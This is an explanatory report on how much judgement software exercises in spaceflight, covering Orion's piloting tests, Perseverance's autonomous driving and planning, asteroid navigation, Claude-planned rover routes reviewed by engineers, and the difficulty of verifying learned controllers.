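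On flight day 4, far from Earth, Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying the ship for 41 minutes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. They compared two thruster modes. One let them move and rotate the ship at the same time, while the other gave them less control but could save fuel, as Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) explains. NASA scheduled Wiseman and Glover to repeat the exercise on flight day 8.

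The astronauts use one hand controller to rotate Orion and another to move it in a straight line. NASA explains that the flight software receives each command and decides which of the 24 small thrusters to fire, and when. A set of backup switches lets the crew continue if a display or hand controller fails. This arrangement fits the minimum form of manual control in the human-rating standard.

After the mission, NASA (2026) reported that the crew had completed the piloting demonstration and that the results would help prepare for rendezvous and docking. Its account gives no Cooper-Harper ratings, so it doesn't show whether Orion achieved the satisfactory handling that the standard normally requires. The tests are good evidence that astronauts can fly Orion near another spacecraft, but weaker evidence that they could take over after a failure during a large burn, because the ship was working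 normally throughout the tests.

### Whether Artemis II carried AI

According to the technical papers, Orion finds its position with geometry and a Kalman filter, calculates its path by repeated correction, and steers with an algorithm adapted from the Space Shuttle. Engineers wrote these methods by hand, and none of them learns its rules from data. Some press accounts have described Orion's navigation as AI, which may be defensible under a broad definition such as Wang's, because the ship interprets pictures and calculates its own burns.

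According to other press accounts, an anomaly-detection tool used to test Orion also ran during the flight. Public evidence does not settle this. NASA's description of Orion's avionics, updated in September 2026, does not mention AI, but it is an overview and could have omitted a minor program. The claim is also ambiguous, because engineers could have run the tool on Earth to examine data from the ship. If it ran on board, it might only have warned the crew and been unable to send commands. To resolve the question, NASA or Lockheed Martin, Orion's main contractor, would need to specify where the tool ran and what it could control.

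NASA engineers are considering onboard AI for later lunar missions. Mikaelian (2026) proposes using the agency's new High-Performance Spaceflight Computing processor, which would provide 100 times as much computing per watt as older radiation-resistant processors.

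## Machine judgement on robotic explorers

Orion's software works out how to carry out a burn that people have planned. Software on a robotic explorer often has to make choices that people have left open, such as which side of a boulder to pass, which rock to measure or how to arrange a day's work. Engineers wrote most of these programs by hand, and even the programs with the most freedom work within limits that people set.

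### Driving to a given point

NASA's Perseverance rover has been on Mars since February 2021. Planners at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, decide where it should go and send it a series of waypoints. An onboard program, Enhanced Navigation (ENav), finds the path between them. The rover's operators usually call self-driving AutoNav.

ENav's main input is pairs of pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby rock shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so ENav can calculate how far away each point is. It combines the points into a height map, a grid with one height for each small patch of ground. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* gives ENav's range as up to 15 metres ahead.

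*MLNav* (2022) describes how ENav then chooses a path:

1. It generates a branching tree of paths that the rover could take from its current position.
2. It sorts them by a quick estimate of their cost, which leaves out the slow check for collisions.
3. It runs the collision check on the paths in order, starting from the top of the list, until it reaches a cut-off.
4. It takes the best path among those it has checked.

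Checking only the top paths saves computing time, but the program may miss a better path just below the cut-off. If none of the top paths is safe, the program has to work through the rest of the list, which *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) describes as slow and computationally demanding.

The collision check has to establish that the rover won't tip too far, overstretch its suspension or scrape its belly on a rock. An exact answer would require simulating how six wheels on a jointed suspension settle on uneven ground, over and over, for every candidate path. Otsu and Ghosh (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, explain that the rover's processor is too slow for this. Their method, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), calculates the highest and lowest positions that each wheel could take and works out the worst case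 for the whole vehicle. For the belly, the test amounts to

lowest possible belly height − highest ground beneath it ≥ required margin

Suppose a rover's belly normally hangs 60 centimetres above its wheels' contact points, and on a certain path the wheels could settle anywhere from 5 centimetres below the surrounding ground to 10 centimetres above it. The belly could be as low as 55 centimetres or as high as 70. A rock 50 centimetres tall would leave between 5 and 20 centimetres of clearance. If engineers require at least 10, ACE rejects the path, even though the rover might have cleared the rock easily.

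ACE rejects some safe paths to avoid accepting dangerous ones. Like Orion's direct method of finding its position, it needs no repeated refinement. Every path has to pass the same fixed test, even when the choice of path is new.

The guarantee depends on the height map, which doesn't show what the ground is made of. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) notes that smooth sand can look safe to a program that analyses only shape. Planners on Earth therefore have to mark such areas as keep-out zones, along with scientific targets and any equipment on the ground that the rover might run over.

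### How much of the driving is autonomous

Perseverance can drive in several modes, which give the software different amounts of freedom. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance in each mode up to 11 December 2025:

| Mode | What the software does | Distance | Share of all driving | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 92.7 m per hour |
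| Guarded | Checks the ground ahead and stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% | 91.3 m per hour |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 82.5 m per hour |

The text of the same paper puts autonomous driving at over 90 percent and doesn't reconcile this with the table. The lower figure is safer to quote for machine judgement, because the software can leave the path that people drew only in the first mode. Other published shares cover shorter periods. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. The Opportunity rover set the previous record of 2.4 kilometres over 14 years.

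The share was higher still in the spring of 2022, when the team cut back on science to reach an ancient river delta quickly. Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, or Martian days, and its software planned 94.8 percent of the distance. Over one three-sol stretch, it covered 699.9 metres without any new path from Earth. Much of this was easy ground. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* notes that the rover set its early records on the fairly flat crater floor, before it had to cross a boulder field at Snowdrift Peak.

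Earlier rovers could also avoid obstacles on their own, but operators seldom let them. According to Rankin and colleagues, autonomous driving accounted for less than 7 percent of the distance on those missions. Curiosity had to stop for about two minutes at each step to process its pictures, and driving autonomously could make a rover four to ten times slower overall. Perseverance has a second computer with a dedicated image-processing chip, so it can usually plan while it moves, and its wheel gearing now limits its speed. In the table, autonomous driving is even slightly faster than driving on instructions from Earth, though the two modes probably covered different terrain. Much of the gain thus came from faster hardware, which made it practical to use judgement that rovers already had.

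China's Zhurong rover landed in May 2021. According to papers from the Chinese team, summarised by Rankin and colleagues, people directed the first part of a day's drive and the rover then continued by itself, using stereo vision to avoid obstacles. Over roughly the first kilometre, the rover drove more than 40 percent of the distance autonomously, but never more than 15.12 metres in one sol. Speed evidently didn't keep these autonomous drives short, since Zhurong typically moved at about 5 centimetres a second, a little faster than Perseverance's maximum of 4.2, and would need only about five minutes of continuous motion to cover 15 metres.

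### When a drive stops

If the software finds no safe path or a measurement goes outside its limits, Perseverance stops and waits for people to look at the problem. A wrong limit can therefore waste a lot of driving time. When the rover landed, ENav could not take it up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit that engineers based on the worst performance of a Curiosity test vehicle on pure sand. This was adequate on the crater floor, but the rover later reached steeper and rockier ground, where it could not use AutoNav at all for two months between March and May 2024.

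Engineers raised the limit after simulations showed this would not harm overall performance. During its later climb out of the crater, Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20 degrees with autonomous navigation. A software update in August 2025 made 14 more changes to driving and positioning. The team could not finish testing in time because its full-scale test rover had lost some of its wheel motors to another experiment, so they sent the update with the untested features switched off.

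The rover also stops if it can't measure its own movement. Visual odometry measures how far the rover has travelled by comparing successive pictures of the ground. Slip is the difference between that distance and how far the wheels have turned. On one sandy slope, Perseverance exceeded 94 percent slip, meaning that a metre of wheel rotation moved it less than 6 centimetres. The science team gave up on that slope and sent the rover elsewhere.

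Visual odometry has succeeded 99.83 percent of the time, but in late 2024 the rover reached ground so featureless that the software had nothing to track. It failed 34 times in 75 metres, 42 percent of all its failures on the mission, and two drives ended early. For the third drive, planners disabled the usual response to a failure and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The onboard software had no authority to relax this limit itself. The planners knew from the rover's mechanical design that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels for 20 metres, and the ground there was firm.

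Small errors in visual odometry add up over a long drive, so the rover may misjudge where a keep-out zone begins. JPL has been testing a remedy called global localization, in which the rover turns five pairs of its pictures into an overhead view and matches this against an orbital map with pixels 50 centimetres wide. The calculation runs on a commercial Snapdragon processor that NASA originally sent to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers but has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory.

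They made the software avoid those parts of the memory and repeat each calculation until two answers agreed to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed a memory check, the next two gave identical positions, and the rover accepted the result. Maimone and colleagues say this was the first time a processor without radiation hardening contributed to a safety assessment on board a NASA Mars rover. Repeating the calculation, like using paired processors on Orion, protects against random memory errors but not against a mistake in the program itself.

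None of the driving software described so far has to learn from data, but researchers have tried adding learned parts. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) tests new ways, including a learned one, to sort ENav's list of paths so that safe paths come nearer the top. In simulated drives, better sorting greatly cut the number of collision checks and kept or improved the success rate. ACE still had to approve the chosen path, so a poor ranking could waste time or lengthen the route, but it couldn't send the rover over a rock that ACE would reject.

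*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) addresses sand more directly, with a learned estimate of how easily a rover can cross the ground. Soft soil and wheel slip affect a drive even where the shape of the ground is harmless. The paper proposes adding this estimate to the existing geometric checks rather than replacing them, partly because geometry works well where training data is scarce.

### Steering by pictures in deep space

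Robotic probes can also navigate from pictures, but like Orion, they rely on radio tracking from the ground for most of a flight. They need onboard optical navigation when they have to react to a small body that people on Earth can't locate precisely enough beforehand.

In September 2022, NASA crashed its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, to change its orbit. For most of the approach, the camera could not distinguish Dimorphos from Didymos, the larger asteroid it circles. The onboard software took control about four hours before impact and steered towards Didymos until Dimorphos became separately visible, roughly an hour before impact. It then switched to Dimorphos and fired the thrusters to stay on a collision course. The spacecraft was travelling at about 6 kilometres a second, so controllers had little time to analyse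 new pictures and send corrections. An error could have made it miss or hit the wrong asteroid, which would have ruined the experiment but endangered nobody.

People disagree about how much judgement DART's software exercised. In *Exploration on autopilot*, an article for the Planetary Society's magazine, Stahl (2025) argues that DART went beyond earlier missions because its algorithm made its own decisions instead of following prewritten rules. NASA's *Report of the Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Relevance Assessment Team (ANDRAT)* (2024) rates DART at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, which is for software that makes "prescribed decisions" during a single phase of a mission. Deep Impact, which struck a comet in 2005, has the same rating. NASA's description seems more accurate. DART's software had great authority, since nobody had to approve its manoeuvres, but engineers had given it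 one target and a fixed procedure for finding it.

OSIRIS-REx, which used onboard navigation in 2020 to descend to a sampling site on the asteroid Bennu, is at the same level. It carried a map of the hazards there and would have backed away if its predicted landing point had been unsafe. Stardust and Lucy rank one level lower. Their software tracked a comet or an asteroid during a flyby, but people made the larger decisions.

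Deep Space 1, a NASA technology mission launched in 1998, is the main exception to this pattern of short, critical uses. Its software navigated part of the cruise between planets for about three months, while a minimal ground team checked on it occasionally. Engineers had planned to let it continue from the cruise into a flyby, but the spacecraft went into safe mode first. As of NASA's 2024 assessment, no spacecraft had made such a transition between phases entirely on its own.

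### Choosing what to observe

When a rover finishes a drive, it is in a place nobody on Earth has seen up close. If it had to wait for scientists to study its pictures and pick a rock, it might lose a day before its instruments could start work. AEGIS, short for Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science, lets the rover choose its first target itself. NASA introduced it on Opportunity and later installed it on Curiosity and Perseverance.

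AEGIS starts with a wide-angle picture. It looks for closed outlines that probably belong to rocks, and measures properties such as size, shape and brightness. Scientists decide beforehand which properties matter most, and the software ranks the rocks accordingly. It then points a narrower instrument at the top-ranked rock. On Curiosity, this is usually ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock and determines its composition from the flash of light. Engineers wrote the method by hand, so AEGIS doesn't need to learn from examples to choose a rock that no person has seen.

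Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2017 that AEGIS had picked the material scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with about 24 percent expected without such targeting. Scientists had to specify what they wanted in advance, so this is strong evidence that the software follows its instructions but weaker evidence that it would pick out something valuable they had not thought to ask for. A bad choice normally wastes one measurement, and scientists can select another rock the next day.

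Another Perseverance program adjusts how PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the rover's arm, samples based on what the instrument finds. Stahl reports that Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover, which should launch in 2028, will use AI in its search for organic compounds. On such missions, software may also have to decide which data to send to Earth first, because instruments can collect far more than the radio link can carry.

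Satellites in Earth orbit have a similar problem with much less time to solve it. Clouds spoil many of their pictures, and a satellite on a fixed schedule photographs them anyway. With Dynamic Targeting, a technique from JPL, the satellite first tilts to look ahead along its path. Software analyses this preview, and the satellite then swings back to photograph the ground below only if the view is clear. JPL tested it in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. The preview covered ground about 500 kilometres ahead. At an orbital speed of around 7.5 kilometres a second, that leaves

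500/7.5 ≈ 67 seconds

to take the picture, find the clouds, decide and turn the satellite.

The software that recognises the clouds is learned, unlike AEGIS. It has less freedom, however, because in this test it only decided whether a picture was worth taking. If it mistakes snow for cloud, the satellite misses a good picture, and if it overlooks a cloud, the satellite wastes some storage. These errors do little harm, so an Earth satellite is a sensible place to try a learned classifier. The test showed that the satellite could complete the cycle in time, but a single demonstration is limited evidence of how many more useful pictures a routine mission would gain.

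JPL is also testing how several satellites could share this kind of work. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a demonstration that could include up to 50 spacecraft and other assets over three years, with first flights in autumn 2024. For example, one satellite might detect an event and prompt another to observe it.

### Choosing the plan

An onboard planner has more to decide than a targeting program because its choices affect the whole spacecraft. Starting one activity may use up the power, time or heat that another needs.

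NASA first let planning software control a deep-space craft in May 1999, in the Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1. Controllers sent the software goals instead of a detailed list of commands. One part, the planner, scheduled activities that would achieve the goals without breaking the craft's operating rules. A second part, the executive, turned the schedule into commands. A third part compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed and how to recover. If the recovery made the original schedule impossible, the planner produced a new one. Engineers wrote the models and rules by hand.

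The experiment started on 17 May, and the next day the software failed to switch off the ion engine at the planned time. Two processes running at the same time within the executive were in a deadlock: each was waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The deadlock depended on a rare coincidence of timing that had not occurred in extensive tests on the ground. The controllers stopped the experiment, found the cause within hours and decided that a repeat was unlikely. On 21 May they ran a shorter version, in which Remote Agent dealt correctly with several simulated faults, including a thruster stuck shut, and the experiment met its objectives.

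The fault was an ordinary programming error, not a bad plan. Before the flight, researchers had checked part of the executive with a mathematical tool and found an error of the same kind, but the code that failed in space was in a different part. The episode shows how hard it is to test software whose behaviour depends on timing, even when engineers have written every line. The spacecraft was not harmed, because controllers could take back command and had time to do so.

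Perseverance's onboard planner has a more limited role, deciding when the rover carries out activities that people have chosen. It can also add optional activities if there is enough energy. Before it came into use, JPL scheduled activities at fixed times, with generous margins because engineers could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be. The rover could finish early and then stay awake, using power, until the next scheduled activity.

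The planner's inputs include the battery's charge, the temperatures of the mechanisms and the progress of each activity. It places activities in the schedule one at a time, and adds the heating that motors and instruments need before use. It also schedules the rover's sleep, because just being awake drains the battery. The planner recalculates the schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity fails or finishes well before or after its expected time.

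The planner's designers gave up some flexibility to make it predictable. Once it has placed an activity, it does not go back and try a different arrangement, so it may miss a better schedule. Engineers also replaced a step that searched for the right heating time with a lookup in a prepared table, which always finishes in the same time. They considered letting the software predict its own running time and use the result to reschedule more efficiently, but decided the gain was not worth the extra code they would have to test.

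Even so, they could not test every schedule the planner might produce, because a slightly longer drive or a colder morning can change the rest of the day, and each recalculation creates more possible schedules. They mainly tested individual functions and then gave the planner versions of plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars. The work began in 2016, and the main test campaign began in 2021. After three short trials on the real rover in mid-2023, the planner went into regular use that October.

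By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols and recalculated the schedule 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol. Under its control, the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and took eight rock cores. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 percent of the optional activities succeeded, which added about 7.7 percent to the work that people had scheduled directly. The larger gain may come from the recharging days that the rover no longer needs, but Chien gives no figure for these. All the results come from the planner's developers, and no second rover did the same tasks on a fixed schedule for comparison.

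When an activity fails, the planner can usually reschedule the rest. A subtler problem arises if one activity runs late and delays a drive past its latest safe start time. People prevent this by setting a cut-off for the earlier activity. The developers report very few anomalies, and none has made the team return to the old method. The team did go back to fixed schedules for solar conjunction, so the rover had less freedom to plan while Mars was out of contact with Earth.

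### Routes from a generative model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints that a generative AI model running on Earth had chosen. This is the most ambitious use of learned software in the rover's driving so far. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

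The model was Anthropic's Claude. It used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the language JPL uses for its rovers. JPL's engineers had first given it information from their years of driving rovers.

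None of this software went to Mars. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. People also edited the route, although JPL announced that it did not need input from human route planners. According to Anthropic, the rover's drivers split the route into shorter segments in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level pictures that the model had not seen showed the ripples more clearly. During the drive, the rover's hand-written navigation software chose the path between waypoints.

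The drives therefore show that a learned model can plan routes well enough to pass review, at least on this terrain, but not that it could safely do so alone. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method could halve route-planning time, but two drives are too few to confirm this, and the company has an interest in a favourable result. The simulation, the drivers and the rover's obstacle avoidance could each have caught a dangerous route, though all three might have missed a patch of soft sand that looked firm in every picture.

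### What agencies still keep on the ground

NASA's 2024 assessment team considered how much more of their own navigation deep-space probes could do. It recommended a demonstration flight from Earth orbit to an orbit near the Moon, at Level 3 of its scale. At this level, software makes routine decisions through most of a mission as long as conditions stay within an expected range.

| Task | What the software could do at Level 3 | What people would keep |
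|---|---|---|
| Finding the craft's position | Calculate it in expected conditions | Take over if the calculation fails or gives doubtful results |
| Correcting the course | Design burns that return the craft to its planned path | Handle anything outside the expected range |
| Changing the planned path | Make slight changes | Verify those changes and make any larger ones |
| Scheduling | Make minor updates to a schedule from the ground | Make major changes |
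| Dealing with faults | Make minor adjustments, or enter safe mode | Resolve major faults |

At Level 4, the software could propose solutions to unexpected problems, but people would still review them. It could act on complex decisions without approval only at Level 5. The team did not expect the technology for Level 4 to be ready within two or three years. It wanted the demonstration craft to navigate without help for at least a month in expected conditions, and suggested deliberately introducing faults to see whether the software recovered.

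In explaining the slow adoption of onboard navigation, the team gave its highest ratings to cost overruns, the fear that new technology would count against a mission in reviews, and the fact that navigation from the ground already works. It rated the technical risk of a wrong position or a badly designed burn as medium. Radio tracking from the ground can measure a probe's speed to better than 0.1 millimetres a second and its distance to within 2 or 3 metres, and no onboard system can match that accuracy.

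The main arguments for change are saving money and antenna time. The team roughly guessed that onboard navigation could have cut the number of people actively navigating the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter on its way to Mars from about five to one or fewer. But the team did not calculate the savings for NASA as a whole, and individual missions have little reason to pay for development and testing when the existing method meets their needs.

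## Why learned software is harder to verify

Showing that a new onboard program is safe to fly is part of its cost. Engineers call software verifiable if they can gather convincing evidence, before launch and within the project's budget, that it meets its requirements in the conditions it will encounter. This is a lower standard than proof that the software contains no errors, which nobody can provide for a large program. Hand-written code with a narrow task can usually meet the standard. A planner with many options is harder to verify, and several of the usual verification methods do not work on a trained neural network.

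### How engineers check hand-written code

Engineers trace requirements to code, so a reviewer can start from a requirement such as "close the valve above this pressure" and find the lines that implement it. The reviewer can also trace code back to requirements, and code that serves none is suspect because nobody has decided what it should do.

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. NASA's strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), can catch errors that simpler measures miss. Take the valve that should open only if the pressure is high and a hatch is closed, and suppose that a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and":

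| Pressure high? | Hatch closed? | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Opens | Opens |
| Yes | No | Stays shut | Opens |
| No | Yes | Stays shut | Opens |
| No | No | Stays shut | Stays shut |

The tests in the top and bottom rows would run every line of the program and produce both outcomes, but the faulty version would pass them. MC/DC requires the tests in the top three rows, which show each condition changing the outcome by itself, and the faulty version fails two of them. Even full coverage can't reveal a mistake in the requirement, such as a pressure limit that is too high.

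Flight software also has to finish on time. If a control program runs once a second, engineers find the longest path through the code and check that the flight processor can complete it within the second. They can do this only if the program limits how many times it repeats a calculation, as Orion's guidance does.

Other tests check how the software handles faults and changing conditions outside the program. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure, such as a frozen sensor reading or a disabled thruster, and check the software's response. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer simulates the same manoeuvre thousands of times, randomly varying conditions such as the ship's mass, thruster strength and sensor errors.

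None of these methods covers every situation. They are persuasive largely because engineers can read the code and see why a few results should hold for many inputs. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite launched in January 2025, is a good example. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, give the formula that normally turns it, which in slightly simplified form is

torque = −*k*_p × pointing error − *k*_d × rotation rate

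The first term pushes the satellite towards its target and the second slows its rotation. Engineers chose the two gains, *k*_p and *k*_d, by hand and scaled them down for the satellite's long axis. They can use control theory to show that a law of this form brings a satellite to rest at its target from any starting direction, as long as the wheels and sensors behave as the model assumes. A successful test that starts 10 degrees off target is therefore also evidence that the law will work from 20 degrees off.

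### What breaks with planners and networks

InnoCube has also flown with a neural network in place of the formula. The network takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the speeds of the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning faster or slower. It passes them through three layers of 64 units and produces a torque for each of the three wheels. The network has about 11,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

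Djebko and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. It repeatedly controlled a simulated satellite while an algorithm adjusted its weights to raise its score. It gained points for approaching the target and lost them for rotating quickly. This scoring discourages fast rotation, but it doesn't guarantee that the software will always stay within a set limit, as a requirement demands.

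After launch, the satellite's operators limited its rotation to 20 degrees a second about each axis. A programmer could add this limit to a formula in a few lines. To build it into the network's behaviour, the researchers changed the simulation and the score and trained the network for another billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight at one step a second. They also had to penalise abrupt changes in torque so that the network couldn't raise its score by switching the wheels back and forth. Training can change any of the weights, so the new network might also behave differently in situations unrelated to the limit, and engineers would have to repeat their earlier tests to find out.

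Full code coverage doesn't help either, because a single run through InnoCube's network executes all its arithmetic, whatever the inputs. Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 39 inputs would take 2³⁹ runs, or about 550 billion, and would cover only one second of flight. Each torque the network commands also changes the next second's inputs, so a small difference early in a manoeuvre can produce a very different sequence later.

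Planning software has this problem even when engineers write every line of it. Ten activities can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and if each activity can finish early, on time or late, each order has 59,049 possible outcomes. Engineers can set limits that every plan must respect, such as a minimum battery charge, but they can't write down the right plan for every situation on Mars.

Timing, however, is easier to verify for a network like InnoCube's than for a planner that searches until it finds a solution, which may take an unpredictable time. The network performs the same arithmetic whatever its inputs, and takes about 38 milliseconds on a small microcontroller that runs the control program once a second. It also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs.

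More seriously, a network's good behaviour in familiar conditions is weak evidence that it will behave well in unfamiliar ones. Networks tend to perform well on inputs that fall between their training examples and badly on inputs outside that range, and no simulator matches a spacecraft exactly. InnoCube's simulator left out two faults in the spacecraft's wheels, which sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting and responded unreliably at low speeds.

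On 17 December 2025 the network turned the satellite seven times, and each time the satellite settled within one degree of the target on every axis. Simulations had predicted this accuracy well, but the turns took 66 seconds on average, compared with 34 in simulation. That timing error hardly matters for a satellite with nothing nearby, but it could matter for a spacecraft approaching a dock.

The hand-written formula had reached the same accuracy in only three of seven similar turns two days earlier. The comparison is unfair to the formula, because its designers had tuned it for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees. Still, it shows that the program that is easier to verify may perform worse.

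The mismatch between tests and flight is worse on exploration missions. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) argue that engineering from requirements assumes designers can specify a system's behaviour in advance, and that this assumption fails on worlds nobody has visited. When OSIRIS-REx reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was so much rockier than expected that the team used images instead of the planned laser-based system to navigate to touchdown. Machine judgement is most useful in such places, but tests on Earth are also least likely to match their conditions.

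### How much a clean test record proves

Repeated trials can put an upper limit on how often software fails. Suppose that a program has an unknown failure rate *p* and completes *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

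*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in total. If engineers then change the software to correct the failure, strictly speaking, the testers should start counting again from zero.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |
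| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The table uses the exact equation because the shortcut overstates the possible failure rate when there are few trials. InnoCube's network completed all 13 turns in its two main series of tests, which rules out only failure rates above about 21 percent. Even that limit is optimistic, because the turns were not independent, as the same satellite made them all within three days with the same wheels.

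A fast simulator can easily run 3,000 trials, but tests with real hardware have to run in real time. If each trial lasted 15 minutes, the maximum length of an InnoCube experiment, 3,000 trials would take a month of nonstop testing. If each trial of a planner lasted one Martian day, they would take more than eight years.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose 3,000 simulations without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1 percent, but one flight in 100 meets a condition the simulator leaves out, and the software fails in half of those flights. Those failures alone make the failure rate 0.5 percent, five times the bound. Running 30,000 simulations would lower the calculated bound without reducing the actual risk.

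More elaborate statistics don't remove this weakness. Conformal prediction, for example, can put a margin around a controller's predicted path that should contain the real path with a stated probability. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) points out that this guarantee assumes the training and test data are alike. Feedback control often violates that assumption, because the controller's actions affect the data it receives.

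### Proofs for small networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case within a model, rather than a sample of trials. To check a neural network that controls a spacecraft, a computer calculates all the states the spacecraft might reach and looks for any that are unsafe. Suppose a craft is between 95 and 105 metres from a space station and closing at 0.5 to 0.6 metres a second. If it doesn't fire its thrusters, it will be between 89 and 100 metres away ten seconds later. The verification program also calculates the ranges that could result from the network's possible commands, then repeats the calculation for each later step. If none of these ranges includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe from every starting point in the original range.

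The ranges must include every state the craft could reach, so they usually include some that it couldn't. This excess can grow at each step until the calculation includes a collision that could never happen. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a controller can fail the check without being unsafe.

Kresse and colleagues also propose a way to correct such a controller. Blocking the last dangerous command may be too late, as with a car already going too fast to stop, so their method works backwards to find an earlier step at which another action would have kept the system safe. They use a learned controller that divides the possible states into cells and assigns one action to each. Engineers can change a few cells and leave the rest exactly as they were, which ordinary retraining can't guarantee. The researchers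 repaired controllers for three simulated tasks, including docking in two dimensions. The method doesn't always find a repair, and when it fails, it reports the result as unknown.

Network size is the main limit on such proofs. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* puts the practical maximum at hundreds of neurons, while the motion planners it studies have millions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, report a significant improvement over earlier tools but still describe scale as the central obstacle. Some tools can't handle large networks, and others make the ranges so wide that they prove little.

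InnoCube's network has only 192 units in its hidden layers, so it may be small enough for a formal proof of its behaviour. Its 39 inputs and long manoeuvres would still make a proof difficult, and Djebko and colleagues list formal verification among the subjects that need more research. A proof would also apply only to a model of the satellite. If the model assumed that the reaction wheels always responded at once, the proof would not cover flights on which they did not.

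### Testing in stages

Engineers can also expose a learned controller to real conditions gradually. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence for doing so. The sequence is meant to break a cycle in which operators don't trust software that has had little testing, and so give it few chances to be tested in flight.

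Every stage of their framework tests the software in a closed loop, in which each command changes the situation the software must handle next. Tests of conventional flight software often use recorded data instead. Recorded data stay the same whatever the program does, so they can show that it runs correctly on the processor but not where its decisions would lead.

The software first controls a textbook model of the spacecraft, then a more detailed one. Engineers next run the software on the flight processor, with a simulator supplying the sensor readings. They then connect real control electronics and reaction wheels. If the software depends on cameras or physical contact, robotic arms or low-friction tables can reproduce the spacecraft's motion in a laboratory. The final test is in orbit.

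Hobbs and colleagues followed most of this path with a neural network on a small satellite. The network chose where to point a sensor, which was meant to stay within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before flight, the team ran thousands of tests with the simplest model, ten with the flight processor and eight with control hardware. The processor tests showed that the network was sending new commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. They also uncovered an error in how the commands were calculated.

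In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from its target when the Sun came too close, as its designers intended. The satellite's attitude usually stayed within 5 degrees of the results from simulators on the ground. Engineers produced those results after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so the match is good evidence that the simulators were realistic but doesn't show that the team could have predicted the flight. The hardware tests did not include deliberate faults, and even with no failures in eight tests, a failure rate of up to 31 percent would be plausible. Testing in stages is therefore better at finding common mistakes than at ruling out rare ones.

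Ground tests can also leave out some of the ways a robot moves in space. In 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. The team first tried the controller on an identical robot floating on air above a granite table, where it could only slide in two directions and turn about one axis (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). The controller's first physical test with freedom to move and turn in every direction took place on the station.

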